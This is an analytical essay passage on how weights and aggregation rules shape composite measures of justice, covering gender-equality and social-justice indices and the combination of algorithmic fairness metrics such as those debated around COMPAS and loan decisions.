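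The European Institute for Gender Equality (EIGE), an EU agency, uses this process in its index of gaps between women and men in the 27 member states. For the revised method in EIGE's *Gender Equality Index* (2025), 125 people with expertise or responsibilities in gender equality compared six domains. EIGE discarded the answers that were too inconsistent and averaged the remaining 54 per cent.

| Domain | Expert weight | Equal weight |
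|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Money | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Power | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Work | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Health | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Knowledge | 0.13 | 0.17 |

These weights make little difference. EIGE combines the domains with a geometric mean, in which the weights are exponents. A country that scored 80 on five domains and 40 on the sixth would get 73.2 if the weak domain were knowledge and 70.2 if it were time. Equal weights would give 71.3 in both cases. Few countries are likely to be so uneven. In the latest edition, EIGE's *Gender Equality Index 2026* (2026), Belgium came sixth with 70.1 points and the EU average was 64.5, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium moves up a slot in EU gender-equality rankings* (2026).

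EIGE adopted the expert weights after calculating the index with 4,800 formulas, which differed in how they filled gaps in the data, in their weights (equal, expert or from principal component analysis) and in the type of mean. It took the median score for each country and selected the formula whose scores were closest to the medians overall. This procedure guards against an unusual result, but it can't show that the weights are right, because a different list of formulas would have had different medians.

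The choice of experts is a weakness, since a panel can leave out some groups or hold views that most people do not share. The question they are asked is also a problem, because they say how important each dimension is, but the formula uses their answers as exchange rates between normalised scores. The experts may not know what minimum and maximum values were used to normalise those scores.

Averaging the answers can also hide disagreement. When Shyamal Chowdhury and Lyn Squire asked development researchers around the world to weight the components of the HDI, the average weights did not differ significantly from equal weights. This could mean that the researchers generally agreed that the components matter equally, or that they held strong opposing views that cancelled out.

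### Asking the public

Weights can also come from a survey of the people whose lives the measure describes, instead of from experts. The sociologist Björn Halleröd weighted each item in a deprivation index by the share of the population that regarded it as a necessity. If 90 per cent say this of heating and 45 per cent of an annual holiday, heating gets twice the weight. But these percentages measure how many people consider an item necessary, not how much worse it is to go without heating than without a holiday. Decancq and Lugo report that similar weights had a limited effect on the ranking of countries in a study of European data.

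The OECD's Better Life Index, launched in 2011, let visitors to its website rate the importance of eleven topics, such as housing, jobs and health, and recalculated the ranking for each visitor. This allows for disagreement about what matters, and it bases the weights on values, unlike benefit-of-the-doubt weighting, which bases them on a country's results. But visitors with different weights can get different rankings, so anyone who tells a government that its country is less fair than another must still say whose weights support the claim.

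People's answers about their own lives offer a less direct route. In a survey that covers both life satisfaction and the indicators, an analyst can fit the equation

life satisfaction = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ + ε

and use the βs as weights. The term ε covers personal factors that the indicators miss. The economist Erik Schokkaert, who proposed this in 2007, would leave ε out of the final measure so that a cheerful temperament cannot hide unemployment or material deprivation. The method therefore copes with Sen's cheerful man better than a measure of total utility does.

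However, if the indicators are closely correlated, the analyst can't estimate their separate effects on satisfaction precisely. The analyst also has to decide which variables are parts of well-being and which are only background. Religious belief, for example, may raise satisfaction without belonging in the index. In a measure of fairness, this method could also give equal treatment in court a weight close to zero, because few people ever stand trial and even a large improvement in the courts might hardly affect average satisfaction.

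Exchange rates between indicators can also be based on prices instead of a panel's choices. Gary Becker, Tomas Philipson and Rodrigo Soares used estimates of the monetary value of life to combine income and longevity in one measure. Decancq and Lugo report that James Foster and Sen consider such prices unsuitable for comparing well-being, because prices are not meant for that purpose. There is also no lawful market to supply prices for votes or fair trials.

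### The Social Justice Index

Weights can also be based on a moral argument, as in the Social Justice Index of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Hellmann, Schmidt and Heller (2019), in *Social Justice in the EU and OECD*, ranked 41 countries by 46 indicators in six dimensions, with scores from 1 to 10. They averaged the indicators in each dimension, then gave triple weight to poverty prevention and double weight to both education and access to work.

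| Dimension | Number of indicators | Weight of dimension | Weight of each indicator | Lowest and highest country scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty prevention | 3 | 30% | 10.0% | 2.4 and 8.8 |
| Equitable education | 7 | 20% | 2.9% | 4.7 and 7.5 |
| Labour market access | 11 | 20% | 1.8% | 3.6 and 8.5 |
| Social inclusion and non-discrimination | 7 | 10% | 1.4% | 4.1 and 8.4 |
| Intergenerational justice | 12 | 10% | 0.8% | 3.8 and 7.6 |
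| Health | 6 | 10% | 1.7% | 3.7 and 7.5 |

With equal weights, each dimension would count for 16.7 per cent. The three poverty indicators are the poverty rates for the whole population, for children and for people over 65. The rate for people over 65 alone counts for as much as all of health, and 12 times as much as greenhouse gas emissions. Poverty scores also vary more than the others. Going from the lowest to the highest poverty score adds 1.9 points to a country's combined score, compared with 0.6 for education. Poverty therefore has over three times the effect of education in practice, although its stated weight is only one and a half times as large.

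Hellmann and colleagues draw on the political scientists Wolfgang Merkel and Heiko Giebler, who consider the three more heavily weighted dimensions the most important to the concept of social justice. Poor people have great difficulty taking part in society and directing their own lives, so preventing poverty is "in a certain sense a sine qua non for social justice". Education gets double weight because participation largely depends on it. Access to work also gets double weight, because jobs distribute income, status and self-respect. Health gets a single weight because failures in areas such as poverty, education and work are a major cause of health inequalities.

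These reasons are partly causal. Poverty counts for more because it leads to other disadvantages, and health counts for less because it is affected by them. In a measure of how just countries are, the extra weight counts some of poverty's harm to health twice, though it would make sense in a guide to where governments should act first. The link between poverty and health is also fairly weak across countries. Hungary ranks ninth on poverty prevention and 37th on health, while Israel ranks 40th on poverty prevention and ninth on health.

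Even if these reasons are good, they show only which indicators matter more, not by how much. Decancq and Lugo think the decisive test of any weights is whether the trade-offs they imply are reasonable. With these weights, three points on health make up for one point on poverty prevention. Latvia, where one person in five reports going without health care because of the cost, scores 3.7 on health. Raising that to Japan's 6.7 would add 0.3 to Latvia's combined score. Sweden would gain about as much by raising its poverty prevention score from 6.8 to France's 7.8.

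Someone could agree that preventing poverty comes first and still think the improvement in Latvia far more important. Equal weights also set a ratio, one to one, and are no more precise than unequal ones. Someone with a reason to think that poverty matters more than public debt can defend giving it a larger weight more easily than an equal one, but will find it hard to say how much larger.

### How far the countries move

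Hellmann and colleagues also publish a ranking with equal weights for the six dimensions. With equal weights, 38 of the 41 countries change rank, but 27 of them move by only one or two places. Eight move by five places or more. The average change across all 41 countries is 2.3 places, and the rank correlation between the two rankings is 0.97. The five Nordic countries take the first five places in both rankings, and the same seven countries take the last seven.

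| Country | Rank on poverty prevention | Rank with published weights | Rank with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 21 | 14 | 9 |
| Estonia | 28 | 25 | 18 |
| Australia | 30 | 26 | 19 |
| Israel | 40 | 30 | 24 |
| Czechia | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| Poland | 12 | 16 | 21 |
| Cyprus | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Hungary | 9 | 21 | 28 |

The first four countries gain from equal weights because they score lower on poverty prevention than on their other dimensions on average, while the last four lose because they score higher on it. How many places a country moves also depends on how close other countries' scores are to its own. Without the weights, Iceland's combined score falls by about 0.3 and it drops one place, while Estonia's rises by 0.24 and it climbs seven places, because scores in the middle of the table are very close together.

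The order of Hungary and Estonia in the ranking depends on the size of one weight. Estonia does better on five of the six dimensions, but Hungary leads by 3.1 points on poverty prevention. With the published weights, that lead is worth 0.94 points and Estonia's five leads together are worth 0.84, so Hungary ranks four places higher. If poverty prevention had two and a half times the single weight instead of three times, Estonia would be ahead. The argument that poverty prevention takes precedence does not determine which of these two weights is right.

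So the high correlation between the rankings is reassuring for some uses but not for others. The weights don't affect whether the Nordic countries do well, but a claim that Hungary is more just than Estonia depends on them.

### A larger weight or a floor?

Treating poverty prevention as a precondition is a reason to set a minimum standard for it more than to give it a larger weight, because a weighted average still lets high scores elsewhere make up for failing to prevent poverty. The United States has the lowest score for poverty prevention, 2.4, yet it ranks above five countries overall. Israel ranks 40th on poverty prevention and Greece ranks 22nd, but Israel is five places higher overall.

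Hellmann and colleagues defend adding up the dimensions by saying that governments can then set priorities, with very good results in some areas and "merely satisfactory" ones in others. But the formula also allows high scores in some areas to offset results that are far from satisfactory in others.

The larger weight also affects countries to which the precondition argument hardly applies. Iceland comes first in the published ranking because it leads Norway on poverty prevention and access to work, although Norway leads on the other four dimensions. With equal weights, Norway is ahead by 0.02. Both countries are among the five best at preventing poverty, so poverty is unlikely to be the main thing keeping their citizens from using their other opportunities, and the argument gives no strong reason to put Iceland first.

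The index could use a floor, ranking countries by their unweighted averages but placing any country that scores below 4 for poverty prevention below all the others. Ten countries score below 4, including Israel, which would fall from 24th to 32nd. Estonia and Australia both score about 4.1 and would stay 18th and 19th. If the floor were 4.2, they would fall to 28th and 29th, lower than they rank with the triple weight.

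A floor therefore needs a justification too, and the best candidate for a floor is the level below which people can't take part in society. The poverty rates in the 2019 index are poorly suited to finding that level because they count people with less than half of their own country's median income. Someone below that line in a rich country may be able to buy more than someone above it in a poorer one. Data on severe deprivation, such as being unable to heat one's home, would fit the argument better, but Hellmann and colleagues did not have complete and consistent figures for all the countries.

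*Social Justice in the EU* (Schraad-Tischler, Schiller and colleagues, 2017) did use such data. It ranked 28 EU countries with the same triple, double and single weights, and on poverty prevention Estonia scored 5.2 and Hungary 4.7. When Hellmann and colleagues recalculated the 2017 scores with the new indicators, Hungary scored 7.5 and Estonia 4.8. The scores are on different scales and can't be compared directly, but the order of the two countries can, and it reversed. The triple weight on poverty prevention then magnified the effect of the choice of indicators.

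### Triple weight in the three invented systems

Giving material security triple weight in the earlier example changes the order completely.

| Weights | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | B and C tie, then A |
| Double for material security | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.62 | B, C, A |
| Triple for material security | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.57 | B, A, C |
| Triple for political voice | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.73 | C, A, B |

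C falls from joint first to last when material security counts three times, but it stays ahead of A when material security counts twice. Someone who agrees with Rawls about the political liberties could instead triple the weight of political voice, which reverses the order. Tripling either indicator puts the three systems in the order that indicator alone would give. Tripling a weight has a larger effect here than in the Social Justice Index because there are only four indicators, so the tripled one makes up half of the total, and because the scores of B and C are much less balanced than those of most of the 41 countries in the index.

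## What happens when several fairness metrics for an algorithm are combined?

Most fairness metrics for algorithms measure the gap between groups in how an algorithm treats people. Some common metrics cannot all be perfect at once, whereas a political system could score 1 on all four indicators in the invented example.

### Criteria that conflict

Bian and You (2025) list 20 fairness measures in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*. Three kinds dominate the debate about fairness between groups, and a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans can serve as an example for all three.

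Equal selection rates, also called demographic parity, require the bank to approve the same share of each group. Equal error rates require it to refuse the same share of the people in each group who would repay, and to approve the same share of those who would default. Calibration requires scores to match actual repayment rates in every group. For example, 70 per cent of the applicants given a 70 per cent chance of repaying should repay, whichever group they belong to. For yes-or-no decisions, the nearest equivalent is predictive parity, which requires the same share of approved applicants to repay in each group.

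In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. According to *What’s Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024), this case started a debate about whether fairness criteria are compatible. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan in 2016, and Alexandra Chouldechova in 2017, showed that calibration or predictive parity generally cannot hold together with equal error rates if the groups have different base rates, that is, different shares of members who would in fact repay, or reoffend.

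Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group X would repay, but only 30 of 100 in group Y. The bank approves everyone whose score is above a cut-off, and it can set a different cut-off for each group. The table shows one cut-off for X and three for Y.

| Group and aim | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Approval rate | Share of repayers refused | Share of defaulters approved | Share of approved who repay |
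|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 48 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 56% | 20% | 20% | 86% |
| Y, equal error rates | 24 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 38% | 20% | 20% | 63% |
| Y, equal approval rates | 28 of 30 | 28 of 70 | 56% | 7% | 40% | 50% |
| Y, predictive parity | 12 of 30 | 2 of 70 | 14% | 60% | 3% | 86% |

Each cut-off for Y matches X on one criterion and misses the other two. To see why, let p be a group's base rate, t the share of repayers whom the bank approves, and f the share of defaulters whom it approves. Then

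repaid loans / defaulted loans = [p / (1 − p)] × (t / f)

For X this is 1.5 × 4 = 6. If Y has the same error rates, t / f is still 4, but p / (1 − p) is only 0.43, so the result is 1.7. With equal error rates, the two groups can have the same result only if their base rates are equal or the bank never approves a defaulter. Equal approval rates conflict with equal error rates for a similar reason. The approval rate is f + p(t − f), so groups with different base rates but the same error rates have the same approval rate only if t = f, meaning the bank is as likely to approve a defaulter as a repayer.

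The conflict is mild if the base rates are close, because a small gap may be acceptable. Some definitions that Bian and You list allow such a gap. The "80% rule", for example, requires the disadvantaged group's approval rate to be at least 80 per cent of the other group's. With equal error rates, Y's approval rate is only 68 per cent of X's.

### Averaging the gaps

Combining the metrics lets us rank the imperfect options, but it cannot remove the conflict. The next table gives the gap between X and Y on each metric, so lower figures are better.

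| Cut-off for Y | Approval rate | Repayers refused | Defaulters approved | Approved who repay | Unweighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Equal approval rates | 0 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Predictive parity | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.25 |

Equal error rates come first, partly because two of the four metrics are error rates, which gives this criterion half the total weight. If the two error rates share one weight, so that each criterion counts for a third, equal error rates still come first, but their lead over equal approval rates shrinks from 0.07 to 0.04. Other weights can change which of the conflicting criteria comes first. Equal approval rates come first if their weight rises above about 0.45 and the other two criteria share the rest equally. Predictive parity comes first if its weight is above about 0.54.

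An average of gaps also doesn't measure how well anyone does. If the bank refused every applicant in both groups, the first three gaps would all be zero. Hertweck and colleagues raise this problem of levelling down and doubt that it is reasonable to impose a kind of fairness that may leave every group worse off.

### From many subgroups to one score

Even a single metric produces many gaps between groups if there are more than two. Two sexes and five racial categories make ten subgroups, which form 45 pairs. Adding one more yes-or-no attribute makes 20 subgroups and 190 pairs. *Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules that turn these gaps into one score, and divides the work into comparison, weighting and aggregation.

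In the comparison step, an analyst compares each subgroup with every other subgroup or with the average, using differences or ratios. Weighting is optional. The analyst can give small subgroups less weight because their figures are less reliable, or more weight because small minorities are easy to overlook. Monnier and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to gaps between subgroups that differ in several attributes, such as young white men and older non-white women.

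For aggregation, a common family of formulas is

score = (|d₁|^q + |d₂|^q + … + |dₙ|^q)^(1/q)

where the ds are the gaps. If q is 1, the score is the sum of the gaps. Larger values of q give large gaps more influence, and as q grows without limit the score approaches the worst gap. A rank-weighted average sorts the gaps by size and gives each position its own weight, much as rank weights do for people. A threshold rule counts the share of gaps above a limit and ignores how far above it they are.

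Research on overlapping groups usually uses the worst gap, which is the highest value minus the lowest. Monnier and colleagues tested it on four unequal profiles, each with four subgroups, a lowest value of 0.1 and a highest of 0.9. All four profiles got the same score because the worst gap ignores the values in between. Three invented profiles show how much the worst gap can hide.

| Profile | Values for the four subgroups | Worst gap | Sum of gaps | Gaps above 0.1 | Gaps above 0.6 |
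|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subgroup left behind | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Two blocks | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Gradual | 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The profile with one subgroup left behind is fairest by the sum of gaps, and the gradual profile is fairest if only gaps above 0.6 count. A rank-weighted average that gives half the weight to the largest gap and splits the rest equally among the others ranks the profiles in the same order as the sum. Under the worst-gap rule, a developer would get no credit for helping the second-worst subgroup in the gradual profile.

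Giving extra weight to large gaps is not the same as giving priority to the worst off, because the gaps alone don't show how many subgroups do badly. If three subgroups have 0.1 and one has 0.9, the six gaps are the same as when one subgroup has 0.1 and three have 0.9. Every rule in the table therefore gives the two profiles the same score, although three times as many subgroups do badly in the first.

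### Seven models and several winners

Monnier and colleagues also tested the rules on the UCI Adult dataset, census records that researchers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained seven models with default settings: three support vector classifiers, a decision tree, bagging, a random forest and gradient boosting. For each of ten subgroups defined by sex and race, they measured the share of high earners that each model correctly identified, then ranked the models under different rules.

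Each of the seven models was the fairest under at least one rule. One of the support vector classifiers was the fairest when judged by its worst gap, but the most biased under every threshold rule. The decision tree ranked poorly under rules that add up the sizes of the gaps, but came first when the rule was to count gaps above 0.2.

These rankings do not show how large the differences between models were. Some of the ten subgroups probably contain few high earners, so chance may have affected the order. Still, a company that chose its rule after seeing the results could truthfully call any of the seven models the fairest.

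Monnier and colleagues generated 1,000 random profiles and compared how the rules ranked them. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs put in the same order minus the share put in opposite orders. The correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 with four subgroups and from 0.49 to 0.79 with eight. Ignoring ties, two rules therefore disagreed about roughly 7 to 14 per cent of pairs with four subgroups and 11 to 26 per cent with eight. The choice of rule appears to matter more as the number of subgroups grows, but real profiles are not random, so these figures are only a rough guide to practice.

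Monnier and colleagues recommend choosing the rule by asking which pattern of gaps would be worst in a given setting. For predictions of reoffending, they suggest comparing how often the algorithm wrongly flags members of each subgroup and counting the gaps above a high threshold, because no subgroup should face a much higher risk of wrongful imprisonment. But with a threshold of 0.3, this rule treats a gap of 0.31 and a gap of 0.8 alike. Someone concerned about that risk would do better to report the worst gap as well.

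### COMPAS under different weights

Kinney's theorem supports weighted sums but does not determine the weights. He illustrates such sums with COMPAS scores for about 7,200 defendants in Broward County, Florida, combining two measures of accuracy, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, with one measure of fairness. All three measures are negative, and values closer to zero are better.

The fairness measure is the gap in false negative rates between Black defendants and everyone else. Kinney's "positive class" is the people the algorithm predicts will not reoffend, so his false negatives are people who did not reoffend but whom COMPAS rated as risky. Other researchers usually call them false positives. This false negative rate was nearly 44 per cent for Black defendants and 29 per cent for the rest, which gives a fairness measure of −0.145.

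Kinney first takes the reciprocal of each of the three results, ignoring the minus sign, so that higher is better. He then tries taking the logarithm of the reciprocal for fairness only. The last row of the table gives the averages with equal weights.

| Measure | Result | Value with reciprocals | Value with a logarithm for fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −0.459 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| Logarithmic score | −0.740 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
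| Gap in false negatives | −0.145 | 6.90 | 1.93 |
| Equal weights | | 3.48 | 1.82 |

With reciprocals, someone who cares only about the fairness measure gives COMPAS its highest value, 6.90. This is odd, because COMPAS is notorious for exactly this kind of unfairness. Kinney offers two responses. One is to accept that COMPAS is even more inaccurate than it is unfair. The other is to judge unfairness more severely by using the logarithm, in which case someone who cares only about the Brier score values COMPAS most.

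The first response is hard to accept, because 6.90 and 2.18 come from measures with different ranges, and nothing makes a gap of 0.145 comparable with a Brier score of −0.459. Comparing COMPAS with another algorithm is more informative. Suppose a second algorithm gives everyone a risk of about 50 per cent, with a gap of only 0.01 between the groups. Its predictions are almost useless, and its Brier score is about −0.5, slightly worse than that of COMPAS. If only the Brier score and the fairness measure count, the second algorithm scores higher overall once fairness has a weight of 0.2 per cent with reciprocals, or about 6 per cent with the logarithm. The formula that converts a gap into a value can therefore matter as much as the stated weight.

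The useless rival even has a better logarithmic score than COMPAS, at −0.693. This is partly because Kinney converts COMPAS scores into probabilities by dividing them by ten, with a score of 10 treated as near certainty, and the logarithmic score heavily penalises confident mistakes. But COMPAS scores are deciles, which rank defendants by risk, so a score of 7 need not mean a 70 per cent chance of reoffending.

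### Weights chosen by stakeholders

Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, build a method for the kind of deliberation about weights that Kinney recommends. It uses eight metrics, which come from three choices. A metric can compare similar individuals or whole groups. It can accept existing differences between groups as legitimate or treat them as the result of systemic disadvantage. And it can cover everybody or only the people who really have the outcome the algorithm predicts. Each metric is a ratio between the disadvantaged and the advantaged group, with 1 as parity. Stakeholders choose the weights, and training then minimises

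prediction error − λ × (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w₈R₈)

where the Rs are the metrics, the ws are their weights, and λ sets how much fairness counts against accuracy. As written, the formula goes on rewarding a ratio after it passes 1, when the disadvantage has switched to the other group, so a builder would need to add a cap.

Rahman and colleagues traded off a metric that compares similar individuals against one that compares whole groups. They did this on the COMPAS data and on a US health survey, where the task is to predict who will make at least ten medical visits in a year.

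| Weights (individuals, groups) | COMPAS: individuals | COMPAS: groups | COMPAS: accuracy | Health: individuals | Health: groups | Health: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 92.6% | 0.87 | 0.92 | 84.7% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 95.7% | 0.81 | 0.93 | 85.1% |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 96.3% | 0.72 | 0.95 | 85.4% |

The weights have the expected effect on each metric, but equal weights in training do not produce the highest unweighted average of the two. In both datasets, that average is highest with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, reaching 0.83 for COMPAS and 0.90 for health, because training also optimizes for accuracy. Rahman and colleagues also found that raising the weight on the group metric close to 1 made both metrics worse on the COMPAS data. Stakeholders therefore need to see the results of different weights before choosing which to use.

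The accuracy figures for COMPAS may be unreliable. Without any fairness term, the model was right 96.6 per cent of the time, whereas predictions from this dataset are usually right about two thirds of the time. Some of the input variables may have revealed the outcome the model was meant to predict.

A more basic problem is that none of the eight metrics separately covers people who did not reoffend. For COMPAS, the metrics called "equality of opportunity" cover people who did reoffend, while Kinney uses the same name for a metric about those who did not. ProPublica's complaint concerned people who did not reoffend but whom the algorithm had flagged as dangerous, and no choice of weights can address it if none of the metrics measures it. The list of stakeholders also leaves out defendants, though it includes public safety advocates, civil rights organisations and social workers. Rahman and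 colleagues inferred the stakeholders' preferences from the literature rather than asking them, so the experiment shows how weights affect a model, not whether real groups would reach a compromise.

*The AR Fairness Metamodel* (Mendez and Kampik, 2026) contains a more general version of the idea. It provides a common notation for fairness measures, each of which gives a result between 0 and 1, where 1 means fair. Its "contextual fairness", which Mendez and Kampik credit to earlier work by Kerkhoven and others, is a weighted sum of any such measures, with weights that add up to 1.

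Some of these measures can only be 0 or 1, so a weighted sum can score a compromise below both of the policies it combines. Mendez and Kampik discuss Australia's child care subsidy, which the government could in principle divide equally by family, at about 1,275 Australian dollars a month, or equally by child, at about 896. If families differ in size, the subsidy cannot be equal in both ways. With a weight of one half on each kind of equality, either policy scores 0.5. A compromise that paid half of the budget by family and half by child would achieve neither kind of equality and score 0. Measures that can take values between 0 and 1 would let the weighted sum reward compromise.

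The measures must also either all rise with fairness or all rise with bias. For COMPAS, Mendez and Kampik propose measuring the strength of the correlation between race and being wrongly rated as high risk. As printed, a result of 1 means the greatest possible bias, so an analyst would have to subtract it from 1 before adding it to the others.

### Putting the worst-off group first

Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, doubts that weighted scores can settle the conflict between metrics. He criticizes a method by Michele Loi and Markus Christen that scores algorithms on six moral principles, including utilitarianism and prioritarianism, and weights each principle by how likely it is to be true. He objects that nobody has a principled way to set the scores or the weights, and that choosing between abstract principles may be harder than choosing which mistake to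 avoid in a particular case. This objection applies less to the method of Rahman and colleagues, in which stakeholders weight concrete metrics for one algorithm.

Buijsman starts from Rawls instead. For access to jobs and education, where Rawls requires fair equality of opportunity, Buijsman favours equal selection rates, usually among people who are alike in relevant respects. For most other decisions he applies the difference principle, choosing the algorithm that gives the worst-off group the highest absolute welfare. He thinks designers should concentrate on the metric that affects this group most, and accept a loss of accuracy only if the group benefits. For loans, he thinks this means focusing mainly on false positives, which are loans to people who cannot repay them. For medical diagnosis, he expects missed illnesses to matter more, at least if doctors check the algorithm's results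 before treatment.

Buijsman illustrates the approach with a 2022 study of mortgage applications by Leying Zou and Warut Khern-am-nuai. A model trained to be fairer cut the gap in approval rates between Black and other applicants from 17.4 to 1.5 per cent, and the number of Black applicants it approved rose from 4,722 to 12,494. But false positives more than quadrupled. The study did not measure applicants' welfare, but Buijsman thinks it plausible that the extra debt left Black applicants worse off overall, in which case the gain in equality would not justify the change.

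To apply the rule to the example of groups X and Y, suppose Y is the worst-off group, each repaid loan benefits the borrower by 1, and each default harms the borrower by some multiple of that. The table gives the total effect on Y.

| Harm of a default | Equal approval rates | Equal error rates | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 22.4 | 21.2 | 11.6 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| 2 | −28 | −4 | 8 |

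Each criterion is best for Y at one of the three levels of harm. Buijsman's rule therefore relies on how much a default damages people's lives, which researchers can investigate, rather than on weights for the metrics. The rule still requires an exchange rate between benefits and harms, and he acknowledges that no single measure of welfare suits every decision.

The rule can also conflict with the metric that Buijsman recommends as a starting point. If a default does twice as much harm as a repaid loan does good, the best cut-off for Y approves only 3 per cent of its defaulters, compared with 20 per cent in X. Lowering Y's cut-off to equalise these rates would turn a gain of 8 into a loss of 4. Buijsman would presumably follow the welfare figures here, since he treats the metric only as a means.

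But that cut-off also refuses 18 of the 30 people in Y who would have repaid, compared with 12 of 60 in X. Those 18 can complain that the bank treats them worse than equally reliable applicants in X, and the benefit to their group as a whole does not remove that complaint. Giving priority to the worst-off group resolves the conflict between metrics only for someone who thinks the group's welfare matters more than this complaint.

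### Pass marks and certificates

Regulators may want a simpler answer. India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, part of the country's Department of Telecommunications, has developed a standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems, according to *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (2025). Researchers have also proposed a combined score with a pass mark, which *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naive Bayes* (2026) describes. It begins with a Bias Index for each protected attribute, such as gender or race:

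Bias Index = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n]

Each d is the distance between a fairness metric and its ideal value. An index of up to 0.1 counts as unbiased. The Fairness Score is 1 minus an expression of the same form, and a score of at least 0.9 counts as fair.

The Fairness Score is meant to cover all protected attributes together, but the printed formula contains only one attribute's Bias Index. It doesn't show how to combine the attributes, and the choice of method can decide whether a system passes. Suppose a system has a Bias Index of 0.02 for gender and 0.16 for race. Subtracting the ordinary average from 1 gives a score of 0.91, a pass. Squaring the two figures, averaging the squares, taking the square root and subtracting that from 1 gives 0.89, a fail. With either method, the system still counts as biased by race under the limit for a single attribute.

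Squaring gives large gaps more influence than an unweighted average would, but metrics without a gap can still offset them. If every other metric is perfect, one metric can miss its ideal by 0.1 × √n before the system fails, which is 0.2 with four metrics and 0.4 with 16. With the four metrics in the loan example, the cut-off for equal error rates scores 0.86 and fails. Adding five more metrics on which X and Y do not differ would raise the score to 0.90, which passes, without changing any loan decisions.

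A certifier can prevent this by fixing the list of metrics in advance and setting a limit for each one. But if the limit were 0.1 for every gap, all three cut-offs in the loan example would fail, because the base rates are so far apart. The certifier would then have to decide which criterion matters most for lending and explain why.

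## Can a combined score show that a system is just?

On the unweighted average, system C scores 0.70 and system A scores 0.60. If the indicators and weights are right, C is more just than A. But the scores don't show whether either system is just, since both might be unjust, C less so than A.

### Comparing without an ideal

In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen argues that political choices require comparisons, not a theory of the perfectly just society. He notes that we can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing which mountain is the tallest in the world. Similarly, people can agree that ending a famine or the torture of prisoners would make a society more just, even if they disagree about what a perfectly just society would look like. *Just and Juster* (Estlund, 2016) sets out this argument and replies to it.

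On this view a combined score has the right form, because it ranks systems without drawing a line between just and unjust. Someone choosing between A and C only needs to know which is more just. Estlund accepts this for the sake of argument but denies that a theory of justice can do without the line. If there were only "more just" and "less just", we could call slavery less just than wage discrimination, but calling it unjust would have no meaning. Sen doesn't deny that there may be such a line, but he thinks theorists should concentrate on comparisons.

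Estlund also argues that people have to work out the comparisons by starting from firm convictions and reasoning by analogy and consistency. Many of those convictions, such as the belief that slavery is a grave injustice, already assume a line between just and unjust. A theorist who sets them aside has less to reason with, even if the aim is only to compare.

Someone who believes that a country without elections is unjust, however rich it is, has a reason to choose a formula that limits how far prosperity can make up for a lack of political voice. A defender of Sen could support the same choice with a comparison, by saying that a country with elections is more just than one without them, whatever their wealth. Estlund's argument therefore gives a good reason to keep the word "unjust", but it doesn't prove that nobody can build a sound ranking without it.

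### What a score of 0.7 could mean

The meaning of C's score depends on what kind of scale justice has.

| If the scale of justice has | C's 0.70 means that | The builder needs |
|---|---|---|
| Only an order | C is more just than A | A defensible ranking |
| Meaningful differences | C is as far above A as A is above a system with 0.50 | Weights and goalposts that make equal steps equally important |
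| A point of perfection at 1 | C falls 0.30 short of full justice | Upper goalposts that mark full justice |
| A line between just and unjust | C is just if the line is at 0.70 or lower | A reason for putting the line there |

When outcomes are uncertain, ranking them from least to most just is not enough to choose between reforms, because the choice also depends on the size of each gain. Suppose one reform would raise a country's score by 0.10 and has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding, while another would raise it by 0.05 and has a 90 per cent chance. The expected gains are 0.040 and 0.045, so the second reform is slightly better.

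Treating 1 as perfect justice is more demanding. UNDP's upper goalpost of 85 years for life expectancy is a realistic aspiration, but reaching it would not make a country perfectly just in health. If the builder uses the highest value in the data as the upper goalpost, the best country gets 1 even if it treats people badly. The score then works like the word "tall", which we apply to a building by comparing it with others. Estlund argues that "unjust" does not work this way, because slavery would be unjust even if most people were slaves.

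Justice could also be a threshold that a system can pass and still have room to improve. Estlund reads Rawls this way, since Rawls allows that an arrangement can be just without being the best just arrangement. On this view, a system that scores 0.70 might be just.

The formula for an average gives no reason to put that line at one score and not another. Any line on the average also lets some systems pass for the wrong reasons. If a system counts as just when its average is at least 0.65, B passes with almost no political voice and A fails with 0.6 on everything. Raising the line helps only if the builder raises it a long way. With n indicators, a system with 0 on one and 1 on all the others has an average of (n − 1) / n, which is 0.75 for four indicators and 0.90 for ten. To guarantee that every indicator is at least f, the line has to be at

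(n − 1 + f) / n

For four indicators and an f of 0.5, this threshold is 0.875. A system that scores 0.85 on all four would then count as unjust, although each indicator is far above the 0.5 that the builder wanted to guarantee.

### A floor for each indicator

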